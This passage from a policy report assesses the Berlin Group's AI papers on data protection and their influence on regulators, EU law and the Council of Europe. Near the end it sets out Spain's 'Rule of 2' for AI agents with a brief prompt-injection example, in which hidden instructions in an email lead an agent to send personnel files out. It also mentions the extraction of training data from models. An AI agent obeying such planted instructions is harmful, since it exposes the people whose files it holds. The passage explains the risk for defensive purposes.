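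The Act departs from the group's strictest recommendation, its 2018 advice against developing AI in fields that lack unbiased data. Under Article 10(5), developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive personal data, subject to conditions, to detect and correct bias. EU lawmakers either did not know of the group's recommendation or evidently did not accept it.

The EDPB has more direct ways to influence how the Act works in practice. In November 2024 it published a letter to the Commission's AI Office supporting formal cooperation, and it had begun work on guidelines for how the Act and the GDPR fit together, as JD Supra reported. By May 2026 it had applied to observe the AI Board's subgroup on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision. The Board brings together the EU countries' representatives on AI. The Berlin Group does not appear in the accounts of these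 efforts.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. One amendment would change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could.

The proposal could limit the EDPB's test for AI models, which takes account of what other people could extract from them. A model might fail that test but still fall outside the GDPR for a company that has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. In a statement republished by Europrivacy, the EDPB and EDPS immediately objected that the proposal seemed to go further than recent Court of Justice judgments.

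The dispute was unresolved in June 2026. The EDPB's chair told Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, that it was crucial not to adopt the new definition. McGrath replied that the definition only put established case law into legislation. The proposal was then before Parliament and the Council, so the GDPR's existing definition still applied.

The EDPB and EDPS have also issued joint opinions on the package, including one on its AI provisions. The EDPB's minutes for May and June 2026 cover the Omnibus but do not mention the Berlin Group. The group's papers may be of little use in this dispute, because the group's strength is explaining technology and the dispute is largely about how to read the Court's judgments.

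## How do national regulators write and use its papers, and who has assessed the effect?

National regulators write the Berlin Group's papers and are among their intended readers, but there is little public evidence that they use the AI papers afterwards. Canada's privacy commissioner led the drafting of the LLM paper but cited other texts when preparing to discuss AI training data with Parliament. Most of the people who have praised the group's influence are regulators.

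### Canada's abstention and later lead

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada abstained from adopting the 2018 AI paper by the International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications, according to the paper's first footnote. The footnote gives no reason, and no public explanation has been found.

The abstention is puzzling because, as Lifshitz reported in *Ethics by design*, the Canadian office had co-sponsored the international conference's declaration on AI five weeks earlier. The group's paper repeats the declaration's six principles, so the office is unlikely to have objected to those. It may have disliked something the group added, most likely the advice against developing AI in fields that lack unbiased data, which went well beyond the declaration. But this is a guess, and the office could as easily have wanted to avoid committing itself before settling its own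 policy. Whatever its reason, the office evidently thought that adoption implied some endorsement, or it would not have needed to abstain.

Five years later, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took the lead. It hosted the Berlin Group's December 2023 meeting in Ottawa, where members discussed a paper on generative AI and LLMs that the office described as its own. The office had a new commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, though there is no evidence that his appointment explains the change.

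Canada's federal, provincial and territorial commissioners also published joint principles for generative AI that month. All eight privacy principles in the LLM paper have a counterpart among the nine topics that the Global Privacy Assembly lists for the Canadian document. The Canadian "safeguards", for example, correspond to the group's "security". The office had therefore worked out its national position while the group's paper was still an early draft, and probably brought some of that thinking to the group. The matching principles are weak evidence of that influence, since most privacy laws contain something similar. The group also started from the GDPR rather than Canadian law, so Canada's position was not the paper's only source.

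### Germany, Norway and Poland

As chair, Germany's BfDI does most of the publicity for the papers and posts the finished versions on its website in German and English. Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, hosted the June 2024 meeting in Oslo at which members adopted the LLM paper and another on data sharing. The two authorities announced the adoptions in a joint statement, according to the BfDI's *Berlin Group with new projects and working papers* (2024). The public thus learned of them in early July but could not read the LLM paper for another five months.

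The main announcement came later still, in a BfDI press release of 27 December, *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024). That is probably why the Polish regulator lists the paper under that date. In the release, Germany's commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called for lawful and transparent use of personal data in training, and for supervision that supports innovation. She said the paper describes how to achieve this. The group had more modestly called the paper a "common starting point" for a conversation among specialists.

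Poland's UODO hosted the June 2026 meeting in Warsaw. Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection, which took part, reported that the agenda included rounds in which authorities described recent developments in their own countries. These exchanges may be part of the group's value to regulators, because an authority that has never dealt with a technology can hear from one that has, even if the group never publishes a paper on it.

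### Who has used the AI papers?

Greece's authority hosts a copy of the 2018 paper and Berlin's hosts the LLM paper, but hosting a paper is not evidence of relying on it. The Assembly's 2024 survey of regulators' work on generative AI merely lists the LLM paper as a forthcoming Canadian contribution. In the same survey, Kenya's regulator said that it advises organisations to follow international standards, "notably" the Assembly's resolution on generative AI. The survey included a question about that resolution, so the answer is not surprising, but similar advice to follow one of the group's papers would be good evidence of use.

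Documents from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada are a better test, because the office knows the LLM paper well. Its *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI* (2026) contain speaking points for the commissioner's appearance before a parliamentary committee. The sheet on training data warns that a model may memorise text scraped from the web and disclose it later, which is one of the main concerns in the LLM paper. As background, the sheet cites the office's investigations, a survey in which 42% of Canadians were "extremely concerned" about the use of their data to train AI, and the EU AI Act. It does not cite the LLM paper. For deepfakes, the office used the Canadian commissioners' joint principles of December 2023.

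The omission suggests that the office considers its own guidance more useful than the paper for addressing Parliament. It does not mean that the office thought poorly of the paper. A commissioner speaking to Parliament needs official positions, and the paper, according to its disclaimer, may not represent those of the group's members.

An enforcement decision that relied on either AI paper would be stronger evidence. The obvious candidate is Canada's investigation of ChatGPT. In its findings, published in 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains that LLMs routinely produce plausible text that may be false. The office could have drawn on what it learned from drafting the group's paper, but any regulator investigating ChatGPT would have needed to understand this. It is not known whether the investigators used the paper. No known court ruling relies on either paper, although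 confirming that none exists would require a search across many countries and languages.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has also been writing guidance on LLMs under Convention 108, an international treaty on data protection. In June 2025 the treaty's committee endorsed a report by two experts, *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025). The report covers many of the same topics as the Berlin Group's work, including memorised data, the limits of machine unlearning and models that run on a user's own device. It also describes a German court reporter whom a chatbot falsely blamed for crimes he had reported on, a case similar to the group's example of a falsely accused professor.

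Barberá and Popa-Fabre did not cite the Berlin Group in their analysis of these risks. They based their proposed framework on Barberá's 2025 LLM report from the EDPB's pool of experts. The resemblance to the group's paper most likely comes from the shared subject and technical research.

The committee then began drafting guidelines. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2025), dated October, is mostly an outline. It builds on the experts' report and does not mention the Berlin Group. A much longer version, *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), followed in May. It cites computer scientists directly when discussing how attackers extract memorised data. The committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November 2026, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*.

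For their report, Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed model developers, companies that use LLMs, auditors and regulators. Few of the organisations had systematically adopted privacy-protecting technologies, and they used differential privacy only experimentally. This was about six months after the Berlin Group had published its advice on the technique, which is a short time for companies to change how they train models. The experts also acknowledged that their sample was less representative than they would have liked. We can therefore infer little about the paper's long-term effect, but the group's technical advice was evidently not yet common practice.

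### Does the group identify problems early?

According to UODO, its president, Mirosław Wróblewski, said at the Warsaw meeting that the group stands out because it notices the problems new technologies raise early, often before lawmakers or the wider public take them up. He added that its documents had for years been a valuable reference for regulators, legislators and technology providers.

The claim does not fit the LLM paper, which the group published two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Several regulators among its potential readers had already acted. Guernsey's regulator published guidance on AI in May 2023. Japan's regulator issued notices on generative AI in June and told OpenAI to take safeguards when collecting sensitive data for training. By September, New Zealand's and South Korea's regulators had published guidance, and South Korea's had also fined OpenAI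 the equivalent of about €2,400 for failing to report a data breach.

AI agents are another topic that other bodies took up before the group did. These are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by searching files or sending messages. The group named them a priority in June 2026. MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025) reports that the privacy authorities of the G7 countries agreed in December 2025 on joint projects on AI agents and smart glasses. Germany and Canada belong to both bodies, so the group's members almost certainly knew of these plans. The Council of Europe's October 2025 draft also covered agents.

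Spain's regulator had gone further and published detailed guidance on 18 February 2026. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, describes its "Rule of 2", under which an agent should never do all three of the following at once:

- process input that nobody controls
- access sensitive information
- act autonomously

If an agent reads incoming email, can access personnel files and can send messages without approval, a stranger could hide instructions in an email and get the agent to send the files out. Removing any one of the three abilities makes this attack much harder. The Spanish regulator had therefore given organisations a usable rule four months before the Berlin Group listed agents as a subject for future work. The group's members may have discussed agents at earlier meetings, but that would not amount to a public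 warning.

Wróblewski's claim is more convincing for some other subjects. In April 1999, eight years before Google launched Street View, the group adopted a common position on databases of images of buildings, as an archived list from the International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications shows. The group was presumably responding to databases that someone had already built or proposed rather than foreseeing the technology, but it took up the issue well before most people had encountered it.

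The group also warned, in paragraph 50 of its 2018 AI paper, that personal data could leak from machine learning systems. It described how researchers had copied one such system by querying it, then made the copy generate examples of the original's training data. Barberá and Popa-Fabre date the first research on extracting data from language models to 2019 and 2020, and the EDPB adopted its opinion on the subject only in December 2024. The group's source was a 2016 magazine article, so specialists knew of the problem, but few privacy regulators were discussing it.

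The Berlin Group mentioned smart glasses in its 2018 paper, eight years before making them a priority, but only to illustrate image recognition. The paper's examples were glasses that Chinese police used to compare railway passengers' faces with those of suspects, and a pair that described the surroundings to people with impaired vision. Many of its other examples came from newspapers, which suggests that public debate about AI was already well under way.

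The best current test may be 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, which the industry generally expects around 2030. The Warsaw agenda included adopting a paper on 6G and integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), in which a network uses its radio signals to detect objects and people as well as to carry data. Such a network might track people who are not carrying a phone. If the group publishes the paper soon, it will appear well before these networks are widely used.

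A paper can be useful even if it comes late. The Berlin Group argued in the LLM paper that regulators need to understand the technology, its risks and the available safeguards to respond effectively. More than 30 of the paper's roughly 75 pages explain how language models work, including an appendix on their internal architecture, and about five cover the privacy principles. Regulators who had to issue guidance within months of ChatGPT's release had little time for this kind of explanation.

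In interviews for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre found that organisations did not understand LLMs well enough to manage their risks, and that some had added a "step zero" to learn about the technology first. These findings suggest that the Berlin Group's paper on LLMs was needed. But the group's slow process left the paper behind newer uses of the technology. Its only section on emerging practices is about models that run locally, and six months after publication Barberá and Popa-Fabre were already writing about agents and chatbots that remember past conversations. The paper's explanation of how models learn from text will stay useful for longer than its account of how people use them.

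### Who has assessed the group's influence?

Most of the available assessments come from insiders. Wróblewski was hosting the group when he praised it. Peter Schaar and John Edwards, who credited it with contributing to the international conference's resolutions, were national commissioners. José Luis Piñar Mañas, who linked its work to the 2008 resolution, had previously headed Spain's authority. They had good access to the facts, but also reason to think well of their colleagues' work. Apart from Wróblewski's general remark, their comments predate the group's AI papers.

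The group's former chair Alexander Dix also promoted its work to a wider audience. *Privacy, Data and Consumer Protection* (Dix 2005), a talk at a United Nations meeting on cybersecurity, listed the group as a separate item in its outline. This does not show whether the audience acted on the group's advice.

None of these regulators cited an independent evaluation, and it is unclear whether any scholar has measured the group's effect on AI policy. Such a study would be difficult because so much of the influence would pass through individual officials. A Canadian official who helped draft the LLM paper could apply the same analysis in an investigation months later without citing the paper or remembering where an idea came from. The official might equally have learned the idea from a G7 meeting or a research paper.

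The Council of Europe's report is easier to trace because it has a named author. Barberá's name is on both that report and the earlier one for the EDPB's pool of experts, and a footnote connects them. The cover of the LLM paper names only the group and its secretariat, and Canada's leading role is known from other documents. To follow an idea from the group into a regulator's decision, a researcher would probably need dated drafts of the group's paper and the decision, and interviews with the officials who worked on them.
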